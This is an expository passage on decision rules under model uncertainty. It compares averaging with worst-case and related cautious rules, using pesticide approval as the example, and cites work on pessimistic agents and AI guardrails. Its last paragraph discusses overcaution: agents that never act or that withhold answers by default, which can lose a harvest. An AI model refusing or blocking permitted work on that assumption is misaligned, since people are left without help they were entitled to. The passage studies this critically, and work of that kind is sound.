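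Groundwater does not respond to a farmer's strategy as an opponent would, so treating it as one will usually be too cautious. A wide search over plans is more like an opponent, because it tends to find plans that the world models are wrong about. Designers therefore have a reason to be more cautious as the search gets wider. But scoring each plan by its worst result across the models does not protect against an error that all the models share.

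### What the rules need from the set of models

Unlike averaging, the cautious rules don't need accurate probabilities for every model. But they still need a model in the set, or near enough to it, that represents the danger.

| Rule | What would make it reject plan *c* |
|---|---|
| Average | A model with the real risk and a probability above 7.7% |
| Worst case over the models kept | One model with a risk above 3.5% |
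| Penalty for distance from the models | A predicted risk above zero, and enough fear of misspecification |
| Hypotheses that are sets | A set that includes risks above 3.5% |
| Bound on harm | One plausible theory with a risk above the permitted limit |

Adding models makes it more likely that at least one represents the danger, but also that at least one raises a false alarm, which is enough to make a worst-case rule reject a harmless option. Suppose each model independently has a 5 percent chance of putting a harmless pesticide's risk at 30 percent instead of 1 percent. With 11 equally weighted models, a single false alarm makes either rule reject the pesticide, so both accept 57 percent of harmless ones. With 100 models, averaging accepts 94 percent and the worst-case rule accepts 0.6 percent. If each model also has a 10 percent chance of missing a real danger, both rules will reject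 almost every dangerous pesticide. Averaging therefore improves with a large set of models if their errors are independent, while the worst-case rule becomes nearly useless because it rejects almost every pesticide, harmless or not.

Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett found a similar problem in 2003 experiments, where extreme pessimism about an agent's future did more harm than good. An agent that never acts may not even be safe. For their 2026 guardrail, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they note that situations where withholding one is itself risky need a separate analysis. If a crop disease is spreading, an agent that rejects every treatment will lose the harvest, and a worst-case rule can account for that loss only if its models include the disease.
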